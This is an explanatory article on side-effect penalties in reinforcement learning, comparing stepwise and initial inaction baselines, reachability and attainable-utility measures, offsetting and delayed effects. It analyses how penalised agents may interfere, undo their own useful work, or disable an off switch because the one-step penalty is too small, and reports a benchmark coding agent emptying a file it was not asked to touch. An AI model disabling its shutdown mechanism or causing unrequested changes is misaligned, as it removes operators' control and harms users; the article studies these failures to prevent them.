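# Stepwise inaction baselines, inaction rollouts and delayed side effects

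## What a side-effect penalty is and why it needs a point of comparison

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its environment that its task did not call for. To discourage such changes, a designer can subtract from the task reward a side-effect penalty proportional to how much the agent has changed its environment. Measuring that change requires another state for comparison, called the baseline state, and much of the research on these penalties concerns which state to use. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its last one. Some harm occurs several steps after the action that causes it, so researchers combine this baseline with inaction rollouts, which are predicted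 sequences of states in which the agent does nothing from a given point onward.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem of side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is quicker and the reward doesn't account for the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. This is one reason to penalise change in general. Another is that Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of an environment may already reflect what people want.

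Current coding agents cause side effects on ordinary computers. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents for such harm on 150 tasks. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and does not append the same content again on a second run. An agent met that requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to touch. The leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the harm that the test looked for. Chen and colleagues chose tasks that had already provoked harm in weaker agents, so the 37% figure does not show how often agents avoid harm in everyday use.

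*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower rates on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, which also contain traps. Of the runs that reached the user's goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorised change, or 4.1% when ambiguous requests are excluded. The benchmark compares each run with a written list of permitted changes, which is practical for three office tools and a fixed set of tasks. A side-effect penalty is meant for settings where nobody has written such a list.

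### States, actions and values

A state is a description of the environment at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to its next state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now is worth 0.9³, or 0.729.

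The value of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect to collect from there if it acts as well as possible. A value function gives this number for every state. Each reward function has its own value function, so the same state can have different values under different reward functions. For example, breaking a vase doesn't change a room's value for moving boxes, but it reduces the room's value for arranging flowers in that vase to zero. Both of the main deviation measures build on value functions.

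The no-op is an action that stands for doing nothing for one time step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. This is easy to arrange in a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, but may not be in the physical world. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, for which stopping abruptly is not passive.

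### The penalty formula

Write $s_t$ for the actual state at time $t$, $a_t$ for the agent's action, and $s'_t$ for the baseline state. The agent's total reward for a step is then

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline state, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that deviation counts against the task reward. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already written an agent's goal as $u - \mu R$, a task term minus a scaled penalty for impact. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form, defining the agent's reward as an outcome minus $\beta$ times the rate of harm relative to a reference action.

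The deviation measure does not distinguish changes the task requires from other changes. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, one that can reach its destination faster by walking through a vase and one that has to make an omelette. Broken eggs are as irreversible as a broken vase. Suppose that the shortcut through the vase earns 1 point more than the detour, that the omelette earns 50 points, and that either breakage produces a deviation of 0.5. If the agent incurs the penalty once, any $\beta$ above 2 makes the detour the better choice, and any $\beta$ below 100 leaves the omelette worth making. Between these values, the agent spares the vase and breaks the eggs only because it gives up so little task reward by taking the detour. If the shortcut earned 60 points more than the detour, no single $\beta$ could protect the vase and still allow the omelette. Armstrong and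 Levinstein had a similar worry, that a large enough task gain could outweigh any penalty, so they put an upper bound on the task term.

The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a gridworld where a person is trapped in a vat and can be freed only by smashing it. In the simplest version, the vat stood on the shortest path to the goal, and an agent trained with only the task reward smashed it, freeing the person, in 98.7% of late training episodes. Adding a side-effect penalty reduced this to 0.3%. Tong and colleagues had to add a separate reward term for the person's welfare to bring the rescues back.

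Krakovna and colleagues split the penalty into two design choices, the baseline state and the deviation measure, because each can create different bad incentives. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that the agent needs a model to predict the effects of its actions. The deviation measure works the same way whichever baseline state the designer picks, so it is easier to explain first.

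### Measuring how far apart two states are

An obvious measure of a side effect is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. The reachability $R(x; y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is the expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ by the best route and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. It equals 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state one step away has reachability 0.9, and a state two steps away has 0.81. The difficulty of returning from the current state $s_t$ to the baseline state $s'_t$ is then $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. This measure gives every irreversible action the maximum score of 1, so once the agent has broken one vase, breaking ninety-nine more does not raise the score.

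Relative reachability repairs this by looking at all states instead of one:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big).$$

$S$ is the set of all states and $|S|$ is their number. The formula averages, over all states, how much harder each state is to reach now than it would be from the baseline state.

We can compute the penalty for a small room with four states, where the agent stands on the left or the right and the vase is intact or broken. Changing sides takes one step, breaking the vase takes one step, and a broken vase can't be mended. Let the baseline state be "left, intact" and the actual state "right, broken", with $\gamma_r = 0.9$.

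| State to reach | Reachability from the baseline state | Reachability from the actual state | Loss only | Loss or gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, intact | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Left, broken | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, broken | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Average | | | 0.475 | 0.5225 |

Relative reachability is the average loss, 0.475. If the agent had crossed the room without breaking the vase, the penalty would be 0.0475, a tenth as much. This smaller penalty comes from discounting, because the left side is now one step further away. With $\gamma_r = 1$, which only distinguishes reachable states from unreachable ones, the penalty is 0 for crossing the room and 0.5 for breaking the vase.

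The measure increases with the amount of damage, but each additional broken vase adds less than the one before. In a room with a hundred vases and $\gamma_r = 1$, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach, which already gives half of the largest possible penalty. Breaking the second removes another quarter of the states, and the score approaches 1 as more vases break.

The attainable-utility measure replaces reachability with a broader notion of what the agent could do. It comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who call their method attainable utility preservation (AUP): a penalty on changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions. An auxiliary reward function serves only to measure the agent's effect and does not set its task. Spilled paint in a factory, to use one of their examples, hampers every objective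 that involves a clean floor, so a varied set of objectives can register the spill even if nobody thought of paint. In the two-state form that Krakovna and colleagues give, the measure is

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of auxiliary reward functions and $V_r(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under reward function $r$. In words: take the average, over the auxiliary reward functions, of how much the agent's best achievable score has changed. Much depends on the set. If each of a hundred auxiliary reward functions has value 1 while its own vase is whole and 0 afterwards, breaking one vase scores 0.01 and breaking them all scores 1, which is proportional to the damage in a way that relative reachability is not.

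Reachability is itself a value, namely the value of a state under a reward function that pays 1 for arriving at one particular target. The two measures therefore belong to one family:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{x} w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big).$$

Each $x$ is a source of value, $w_x$ is its weight, and $f$ turns a difference in value into a score. The sources are target states in relative reachability and auxiliary reward functions in attainable utility. Both methods compare two states by calculating the difference in their values for each source.

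The designer chooses the function $f$ separately from the measure. The truncated difference, $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$, counts only losses, while the absolute difference, $f(d) = |d|$, also counts gains. Suppose three auxiliary reward functions have values 10, 4 and 6 in the baseline state and 7, 4 and 8 in the actual state. The truncated score is (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1, and the absolute score is (3 + 0 + 2)/3, about 1.67. Relative reachability as first defined uses the truncated difference and attainable utility uses the absolute difference, but a designer can combine either measure with either function.

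Turner and colleagues use the case of shutdown to defend penalizing an agent for gains in auxiliary value as well as losses. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. In the baseline state it is off and every auxiliary value is 0. If it disables the switch, it stays on and each auxiliary value is, say, 5. The truncated score, which counts only losses, is then 0, so the agent receives no penalty for avoiding correction, while the absolute score is 5. Krakovna and colleagues note that, because the absolute difference also penalizes improvements, it can hold the agent back from desirable change more than truncation does.

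### Choosing the baseline state

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, $s'_t = s_0$, which works well as long as the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, the agent is also penalised for changes it did not cause, such as the turning hands of a clock. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to show the consequence. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten, every state that contains the sushi is out of reach, and an agent whose penalty uses the starting state is penalised for the loss. It can get a lower penalty by knocking the dish off the belt. Preventing a change that the agent did not cause, in order to lower the penalty, is called interference. *Avoiding Side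 Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later turned the idea into a formal test. The test sets the task reward to zero, leaving only the auxiliary reward for avoiding side effects. If any behaviour then earns more reward than the default course of action, such as doing nothing, there is an incentive to interfere.

The initial inaction baseline removes the cause of this problem by letting the world change in the comparison too. It is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode (one complete run of the task). If the environment is deterministic and $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ when the agent takes the no-op, then the baseline state at time $t$ is $I$ applied $t$ times to $s_0$. For example, if a clock reads noon when the agent starts, then an hour later it still reads noon in the starting-state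 baseline, but it reads one o'clock in the initial inaction baseline, like the real clock. In Sushi, the person eats in the baseline as well, so the missing dish adds nothing to the penalty. The two baselines are the same if nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

Armstrong and Levinstein had used a similar baseline, the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. This differs slightly from a run of no-ops because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Neither baseline has to describe a good outcome. If a vase was going to fall anyway, it also falls in the baseline, so the agent is not penalized for letting it fall.

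The initial inaction baseline always compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. Whatever the agent has achieved since then, including the result its designer wanted, therefore counts as deviation at every later step. This encourages offsetting, in which the agent collects the reward for an action and can then lower its penalty by undoing the action's effects.

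## Comparing each action with doing nothing from the previous state

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive for offsetting by making a new prediction at every step and discarding the old one. After each action, the program that computes the reward predicts where a no-op would have led from the state just before that action. It then measures how far the actual state is from the predicted one and subtracts that distance from the reward for that step.

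As before, $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ when the agent takes the no-op. The two inaction baselines are then

$$\text{initial: } s'_{t+1} = I^{t+1}(s_0), \qquad \text{stepwise: } s'_{t+1} = I(s_t),$$

where $I^{t+1}$ means applying $I$ a total of $t+1$ times. With the stepwise baseline, the agent's total reward for a step becomes

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; I(s_t)).$$

The actual state and the baseline state both follow from $s_t$, so both include the effects of whatever the agent did before time $t$. If a robot moved a chair ten minutes ago, the chair is in its new place in both states, so the move adds nothing to the current penalty.

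### The vase on the conveyor belt

*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018), an early version of the paper on stepwise relative reachability by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, gives the standard example of offsetting. A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. In the gridworld they later built from this example, the agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

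The remaining numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the vase would break at step 5 if the agent did nothing, and the agent saves it with its action at step 5. The penalty is 1 for each step on which the vase is broken in only one of the two states.

With the initial inaction baseline, the baseline vase is broken for 16 steps, from step 5 to step 20. An agent that leaves the rescued vase safely on the floor gets a penalty of 16 and ends with 34. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks at step 8, its state differs from the baseline only at steps 5, 6 and 7. It then gets a penalty of 3 and ends with 47.

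| What the agent does | Task reward | Penalty, initial inaction | Total | Penalty, stepwise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and keeps it safe | 50 | 16 | 34 | 1 | 49 |
| Rescues the vase, then puts it back | 50 | 3 | 47 | 1 | 49 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 1 at step 5, because a no-op then would have let the vase fall. At step 6 the vase is already on the floor and a no-op would leave it there, so the penalty is 0. Putting the vase back doesn't reduce the total penalty. This crude measure doesn't penalize putting it back, since the vase is still whole one step later, but a measure that took the coming fall into account would add a second penalty.

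A heavier penalty makes the initial inaction agent behave worse. If $\beta$ is 4 instead of 1, keeping the vase safe yields 50 − 64 = −14, less than the agent would get for ignoring the vase. Rescuing and then destroying it still yields 38. A longer episode also increases the penalty for keeping the vase safe. Over 100 steps, with $\beta$ back at 1, that penalty would be 96, while the stepwise penalty would still be 1.

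The same problem can arise in any task whose results outlast the reward for them. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart. A designer could in principle prevent this by also rewarding the agent for leaving the results in place, but Lindner and colleagues point out that nobody can assign a reward to every consequence except in simple tasks. Offsetting can also do more harm the longer the agent waits because, as Naiff and Goel observe, people may have made decisions that rely on the change by then.

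### Why the incentive disappears

With the initial inaction baseline, the agent collects the reward once but keeps receiving the penalty, so offsetting helps it. The stepwise baseline instead ties the penalty to the same transition as the reward, where a transition is the move from one state to the next. At step 5, the agent weighs a reward of 50 against a penalty of 1, and it can't recover the 1 later because penalties are never negative. This removes all offsetting incentives, including desirable ones.

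However, the initial inaction baseline doesn't always cause offsetting. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and the truncated difference, relative reachability counts only permanent losses of options. After the rescue, the actual vase is whole and the baseline vase is broken. The agent could still reach the broken state by putting the vase back, so it has lost no options relative to the baseline. The penalty is therefore 0, which leaves the agent nothing to offset.

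The incentive returns if we use the absolute difference or discount reachability. The absolute difference also counts gains, and the whole vase is reachable from the actual state but not from the baseline. Averaged over just the two states "whole" and "broken", this gives 0.5 per step. With a discount of $\gamma_r = 0.9$ and a vase that takes three steps to break, the broken state has reachability 0.729 from the actual state and 1 from the baseline state. The loss is 0.271, or about 0.14 averaged over the two states, and the agent can reduce it to zero by letting the vase break.

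Krakovna and colleagues found this pattern in their gridworld. When they combined relative reachability penalties with the initial inaction baseline, the agent left the rescued vase alone only under the undiscounted, losses-only version. With the stepwise baseline, it did so under every penalty. The undiscounted version, however, does not penalize disruption that the agent could reverse, however tedious the reversal. They conclude that a designer who also wants to penalize reversible changes has to use the stepwise baseline.

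### The AUP penalty and its scaling term

AUP has the stepwise comparison built into its formula. Turner and colleagues write it with Q-values. The Q-value $Q_i(s, a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect under auxiliary reward function $R_i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on acts as well as possible for $R_i$. With $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the penalty is

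$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i} \big| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \big|.$$

The baseline is stepwise because both terms start from the same state $s$. If the environment is deterministic and the auxiliary rewards depend only on the state, each term equals $\gamma\,|V_i(s_{t+1}) - V_i(I(s_t))|$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Apart from $\gamma$ and the averaging, this is the attainable-utility measure with $I(s_t)$ as the baseline state.

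Writing the penalty this way lets an AUP agent make the one-step comparison without a model of the environment. The agent can learn $Q_i(s, \varnothing)$ by trial and error, as it learns the value of any other action. To compute the state form, Krakovna and colleagues gave their program a perfect model, from which it could look up the result of a no-op.

The size of the sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scale, which is the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary reward functions after a no-op. The agent's total reward for a step is then

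$$r(s, a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{Penalty}(s, a)}{\sum_{i} Q_i(s, \varnothing)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ takes the place of $\beta$, and the sum in the denominator is the scale. Suppose the three auxiliary reward functions from the earlier example now have Q-values of 10, 4 and 6 for the no-op and 7, 4 and 8 for some other action. The penalty is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 and the scale is 20, so the penalty divided by the scale is 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, about 0.17 is subtracted from the agent's reward for the action. If we multiplied all the auxiliary rewards by 100, the penalty would be 500 and the scale 2,000, and the amount subtracted would stay the same.

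The scaling also gives $\lambda$ a fixed reference point. In most of their gridworlds the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. After that it can't pursue any auxiliary reward function, so every $Q_i$ for the final move is 0. The penalty then equals the scale, and the agent's net reward is $1 - \lambda$. It still gains 0.33 when $\lambda$ is 0.67, but it never finishes the task when $\lambda$ is above 1.

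Later papers vary the formula. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, divide the sum by the number of auxiliary reward functions and leave out the scale, so the designer has to fit $\lambda$ to the units of the auxiliary rewards. Tong and colleagues keep the stepwise comparison but average only the losses. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) averages the same type of absolute difference, computed from the agent's beliefs about the state, and lets the designer include an auxiliary function for whether the off switch still works.

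### Doing nothing costs nothing

Whenever the agent takes the no-op, the actual state and the stepwise baseline state are the same, so the penalty is zero regardless of the agent's earlier actions. With the initial inaction baseline, doing nothing is guaranteed a zero penalty only if the agent has never acted. In the vase example, the agent received a penalty of 1 at every step after the rescue while it stood still.

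The stepwise penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to interfere with events around it. In Krakovna and colleagues' test for interference, the task reward is zero. An agent that does nothing throughout ends with a total of 0, and since penalties are never negative, no other behaviour can do better. For the same reason, an agent that prefers inaction to the alternatives without the penalty will still prefer it with the penalty. Turner used this in 2018 to show that if an agent would leave its off switch alone without the penalty, it will also do so with it.

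*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a test suite based on the cellular automaton Game of Life, notes that inaction can lead to a distribution of states when the environment is random. A program that used the state form to compare one random outcome with another could then find a difference even if the agent did nothing. The AUP form avoids this because Q-values are expectations, and the two terms are identical when the action is the no-op.

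*SafeLife 1.0* also warns that the stepwise baseline may make agents likely to do nothing when safety requires them to act. If a rescue earns no task reward, the agent incurs a penalty for carrying it out and none for standing by.

### The Markov property

The stepwise penalty depends only on the previous state and the action. The initial inaction baseline lacks this Markov property. If the agent in the vase example had taken the vase off the belt at step 3, the penalty would be 0 at step 4, when the baseline vase is still whole, and 1 at step 5, when the baseline vase is broken, although nothing in the room has changed. To predict its penalty, the agent would have to know how many steps have passed since the start, which it can't observe in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds.

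Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward has this property, so Turner and colleagues could prove that Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience, converges on the AUP reward. The property also makes the stepwise baseline usable when there are no separate episodes, and so no obvious starting point for a run of no-ops.

In a July 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, Krakovna suggested two ways of giving the initial inaction baseline the same property. The designer could sample a single baseline state from the inaction rollout from the initial state, or compute one penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's own policy with the inaction rollout. Flo, who summarized the post for a newsletter, doubted that the second would make learning easier, since the penalty would depend on the agent's entire policy. Krakovna replied that the designer could sample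 one rollout of that policy, but agreed that this requires a complete model of the environment. An inaction rollout requires only a model of what the no-op does.

### Where the idea came from

The stepwise comparison developed in 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish and discuss their work. Turner was trying to separate an agent's effects from those of the people around it. Suppose a robot pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it. If the comparison assumes that the robot never acted, the vase survives in that scenario, so the robot is penalized for the person's decision. Turner proposed recalculating at every step which effects depended on the robot acting. A commenter said this would also avoid penalizing the same action repeatedly and so might prevent offsetting.

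Turner used this comparison in the first AUP proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, in September 2018. The agent evaluates a whole plan, such as opening a door, walking across the room and sitting down. It first compares doing nothing for three steps with opening the door and then doing nothing for two. It then compares opening the door and doing nothing for two steps with opening the door, walking across the room and doing nothing for one. Finally, it compares that last sequence with the full plan. Each action therefore gets its own penalty. Turner chose this design to prevent ex post offsetting, the post's term for undoing an effect after it has happened. The post lists ex ante offsetting, in which an agent arranges in advance for a later action to have a smaller measured impact, as a separate problem that needs a further safeguard.

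Krakovna and colleagues at first attributed offsetting to the deviation measure. The 2018 version of their paper considered only the starting state and initial inaction baselines, and relied on a measure that penalizes irreversible changes more than reversible ones. In February 2019, Turner and colleagues introduced the new baseline under the name "stepwise inaction". Krakovna and colleagues then adopted it in a revised version of their paper and tested it against the other two. Turner (2022) explains in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that switching between the three baselines in AUP only requires changing the term $Q_i(s, \varnothing)$.

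### What each baseline assumes about the world

Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world came to be arranged in a way that helps people reach their goals. The assumption behind the starting state is that people had already put things where they wanted them. The assumption behind initial inaction is that people had set useful processes going, such as a belt that carries food to a diner. The assumption behind stepwise inaction is that these processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does.

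Suppose the owner of the rescued vase fills it with flowers and puts it on a table. In the initial inaction baseline the vase is still in pieces, so the agent keeps being penalized for the intact vase even though its owner is now using it. In the stepwise baseline the flowers are part of the present state. Turner had made a related complaint in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, that an agent with the initial inaction baseline tries to preserve the opportunities of an old course of events, while the present moves further from that course over time.

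Krakovna attaches less meaning to the baseline. In the discussion below the 2020 post, Krakovna explained that it represents what happens by default, not what should happen, and is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes it as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging performance. The two readings differ when the default is bad. Krakovna doesn't consider this a fault in the baseline, because the agent isn't responsible for the default. On Turner and colleagues' reading, a bad default suggests that the assumption behind the baseline doesn't fit the environment.

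Treating people's reactions as part of the default has a drawback. Turner had already pointed out in 2018 that an agent penalized for other people's actions has a reason to restrain them, while an agent that isn't penalized for those actions has a reason to let people cause side effects it would be penalized for causing itself. The commenter who had welcomed the stepwise comparison raised the same concern and added that it extends beyond people. When an action starts any process that takes several steps, the result is already part of the baseline by the time it appears.

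## Finding the delayed effects that the one-step comparison misses

A delayed effect appears one or more time steps after the action that caused it. The stepwise inaction baseline can miss such effects because, as Lindner and colleagues note, it ignores everything the agent did before its last action. How much harm goes unpenalized depends on the deviation measure and on whether the agent could still have prevented the harm after taking the action that led to it.

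### A vase dropped from a tall building

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Suppose the agent acts once per second and pushes the vase off a balcony 30 metres up. The fall takes about 2.5 seconds, so the vase breaks during the third step. The deviation measure in this table counts the vases broken in one state but not the other.

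| Step | Agent's action | Actual state after the step | Baseline state | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pushes the vase | In the air, 5 metres down | On the balcony | 0 |
| 2 | Anything | In the air, 20 metres down | In the air, 20 metres down | 0 |
| 3 | Anything | Broken | Broken | 0 |
| 4 | Anything | Broken | Broken | 0 |

At step 1 the two states differ, but the falling vase is still whole, so the count is 0. From step 2 onward, the baseline starts from a state where the vase is already in the air, and doing nothing for a second doesn't stop it. The agent therefore breaks the vase and receives no penalty. With the initial inaction baseline, the vase would still be on the balcony in the baseline state, so the agent would receive a penalty of 1 at step 3 and every later step.

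A measure that also compared positions would register a difference at step 1, because the vase is 5 metres below the balcony. But it would register the same difference if the agent had carried the vase 5 metres into the flat, so the penalty would not reflect the coming breakage. Adding more features doesn't help if they all describe the present. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post on subagents, discusses the twenty billion questions proposal, which compares the expected values of a very large number of variables. Such a measure registers the coming breakage in time only if some of the variables concern the vase's future.

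Whether an effect counts as delayed also depends on the length of a time step. A vase that falls off a one-metre table hits the floor after about 0.45 seconds. If the agent acts once per second, the vase breaks in the same step in which the agent knocks it, and the penalty is 1. If the agent acts ten times per second, the fall takes five steps and the penalty is 0. Making a robot react faster can therefore remove part of the side-effect penalty, even if the formula stays the same.

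### Why the deviation measure matters

Relative reachability and attainable utility handle the falling vase better because they compare what the agent could still achieve from each state. We can use their formulas to work out which delayed effects they catch, without running an experiment.

Suppose there is only one auxiliary reward function, which gives a reward of 1 when the agent puts flowers in the vase. While the vase is on the balcony, this takes two steps, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the value is 0.81. Once the vase is in the air and the agent can't catch it, the value is 0. The attainable-utility measure therefore gives a penalty of 0.81 at step 1, two steps before the vase breaks. The agent would have received the same penalty for smashing the vase on the spot. Later steps add no penalty because the value is 0 in both states.

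Relative reachability gives a similar result. Suppose the vase can stand in nine places, be in the air at either of two heights, or lie broken, which makes twelve states if we ignore where the agent is. From the balcony, the agent can bring about all twelve. One second after the push, only three remain reachable: the two heights and the broken vase. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalty is 9/12, or 0.75. Smashing the vase immediately would leave only one reachable state, for a penalty of 11/12, or about 0.92. The fall gets a slightly smaller penalty because the two in-air states become unreachable later, from both the actual state and the baseline state.

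Suppose the agent takes a vase from the floor and puts it on a moving conveyor belt, an example from Krakovna and colleagues' stepwise paper. The vase will fall off the end and break in five steps, but until then the agent can remove it in one step. If the flowers were two steps away before, they are now three steps away, and the value drops from 0.81 to 0.729, a penalty of 0.081. If the agent then stands still, every later comparison is between two identical states and adds no penalty. The vase breaks, and the total penalty is a tenth of what it was for the balcony.

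Without discounting, the penalty for putting the vase on the belt is zero, because the agent can reverse the move. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post about the gridworld experiments, makes the same point about taking the vase off.

The two vases differ in whether the agent could still save them. A delayed effect is avertable if the agent could still prevent it after the action that set it in motion, and unavertable otherwise. Reachability and value measures detect unavertable effects immediately. They mostly miss avertable ones because they are calculated as if the agent will do whatever is best for the auxiliary reward function, including fetching the vase back, whether or not it actually will.

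We can put an upper limit on the penalty for an avertable effect. Suppose the agent needs $k$ steps to get from the actual state back to the baseline state, and the auxiliary rewards are never negative. By going back first, the agent can still obtain at least $\gamma^k$ times the baseline value, so

$$V_i(s'_{t+1}) - V_i(s_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1 - \gamma^k)\, V_i(s'_{t+1}).$$

For the belt, $k$ is 1, and the limit is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, which equals the penalty above. The formula depends on how long it would take to avert the harm, but not on the harm itself. With a discount factor of 0.996, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is at most 0.4% of the value at stake for an effect that the agent could reverse in one step. It rises to as much as 33% for an effect that would take 100 steps to reverse, so the penalty is noticeable when repairs take many steps.

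Oddly, this means that a robot fast enough to run downstairs and catch the vase would receive a smaller penalty for dropping it than a slow robot would, even if neither tries to catch it.

The agent may still receive a large penalty later if it takes a step away from the belt that leaves too little time to save the vase, when a no-op would have left just enough. The value is then 0 in the actual state but not in the baseline state. However, the agent can avoid this penalty by standing still until the vase can no longer be saved, since a no-op is never penalized.

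When used with reachability or attainable utility, the one-step comparison can penalize some delayed effects. It penalizes dropping a vase from a high-rise, for example, unless the agent could catch it. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes the comparison as not penalizing delayed side effects by default, and a comment below *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* makes the stronger claim that, without rollouts, the stepwise baseline "fails to penalize any delayed effects". Both statements are correct for measures that compare present features, but too broad for reachability and attainable utility. The vase on the belt is a better example of what these two measures miss.

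### The off-switch example

Turner and colleagues give an example of an avertable effect more important than a broken vase. An agent will enter a shutdown state unless it disables its off switch within the first two time steps. The only auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent is still on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250.

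The AUP penalty for disabling the switch at the first step depends on what the agent would do after the no-op.

| What follows the no-op | Value of disabling now | Value of the no-op | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action for the auxiliary reward function | 250 | 249 | 1 |
| More no-ops, until shutdown | 250 | 0 | 250 |

The one-step comparison corresponds to the first row, because $Q_i(s, \varnothing)$ assumes the best action for $R_i$ from the second step on. If the aim is to stay on, the best action at the second step is to disable the switch. The formula therefore compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later, and the shutdown doesn't occur in either case. Turner and colleagues conclude more generally that the penalty is too small whenever the best policy for an auxiliary reward function would produce the same gain one step later.

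The 249 is 0.996 × 250, the value of disabling the switch one step later if the agent earns nothing while it waits. But the agent is still on during that step and earns 1, so waiting is also worth 250 and the penalty is 0. Turner's 2022 thesis keeps the original figures. The argument doesn't depend on them, because either penalty is negligible next to 250.

The difference is large enough to change what the agent does. With $\lambda = 0.67$ and a scale of 249, a penalty of 1 reduces the agent's reward by about 0.003. Finishing the task still earns it a net 0.33, so it disables the switch and continues, as the one-step version did in Turner and colleagues' tests. A penalty of 250 on the same scale would reduce the reward by 0.67. Disabling the switch and finishing the task would then give the agent a negative net reward, so it would do better to accept the shutdown.

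The penalty also depends on when the agent acts. At the second step, a no-op leads straight to shutdown, so disabling the switch then gives a penalty of about 250 even with the one-step comparison. The agent avoids that penalty by disabling the switch one step earlier. An inaction rollout fixes this by following the no-op with further no-ops, so the comparison includes the shutdown even at the first step.

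A designer can also penalize disabling the off switch by choosing a different auxiliary function. The off-switch function in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the agent disables the switch. The method compares the function's expected values directly, instead of the best values the agent could achieve later, so it doesn't matter that the agent could have disabled the switch at the next step. The penalty is 1, the largest possible for a single function of this type.

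That solution works because the designer knew which mechanism to watch. If the function measured only whether the vase is whole, the same method would miss the fall from the balcony, since a falling vase is still whole. The method would need a function that measures whether the vase is about to break.

### Checking an environment for effects that will escape

A designer can work out in advance which effects the one-step comparison will miss by taking each possible effect and asking the following questions.

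1. Does the effect appear in the state immediately after the action? If it does, the comparison catches it with any deviation measure that registers this type of change.
2. If it appears later, does the deviation measure compare present features or achievable values? With present features the effect escapes, unless one of the features records its cause, as the working off switch does.
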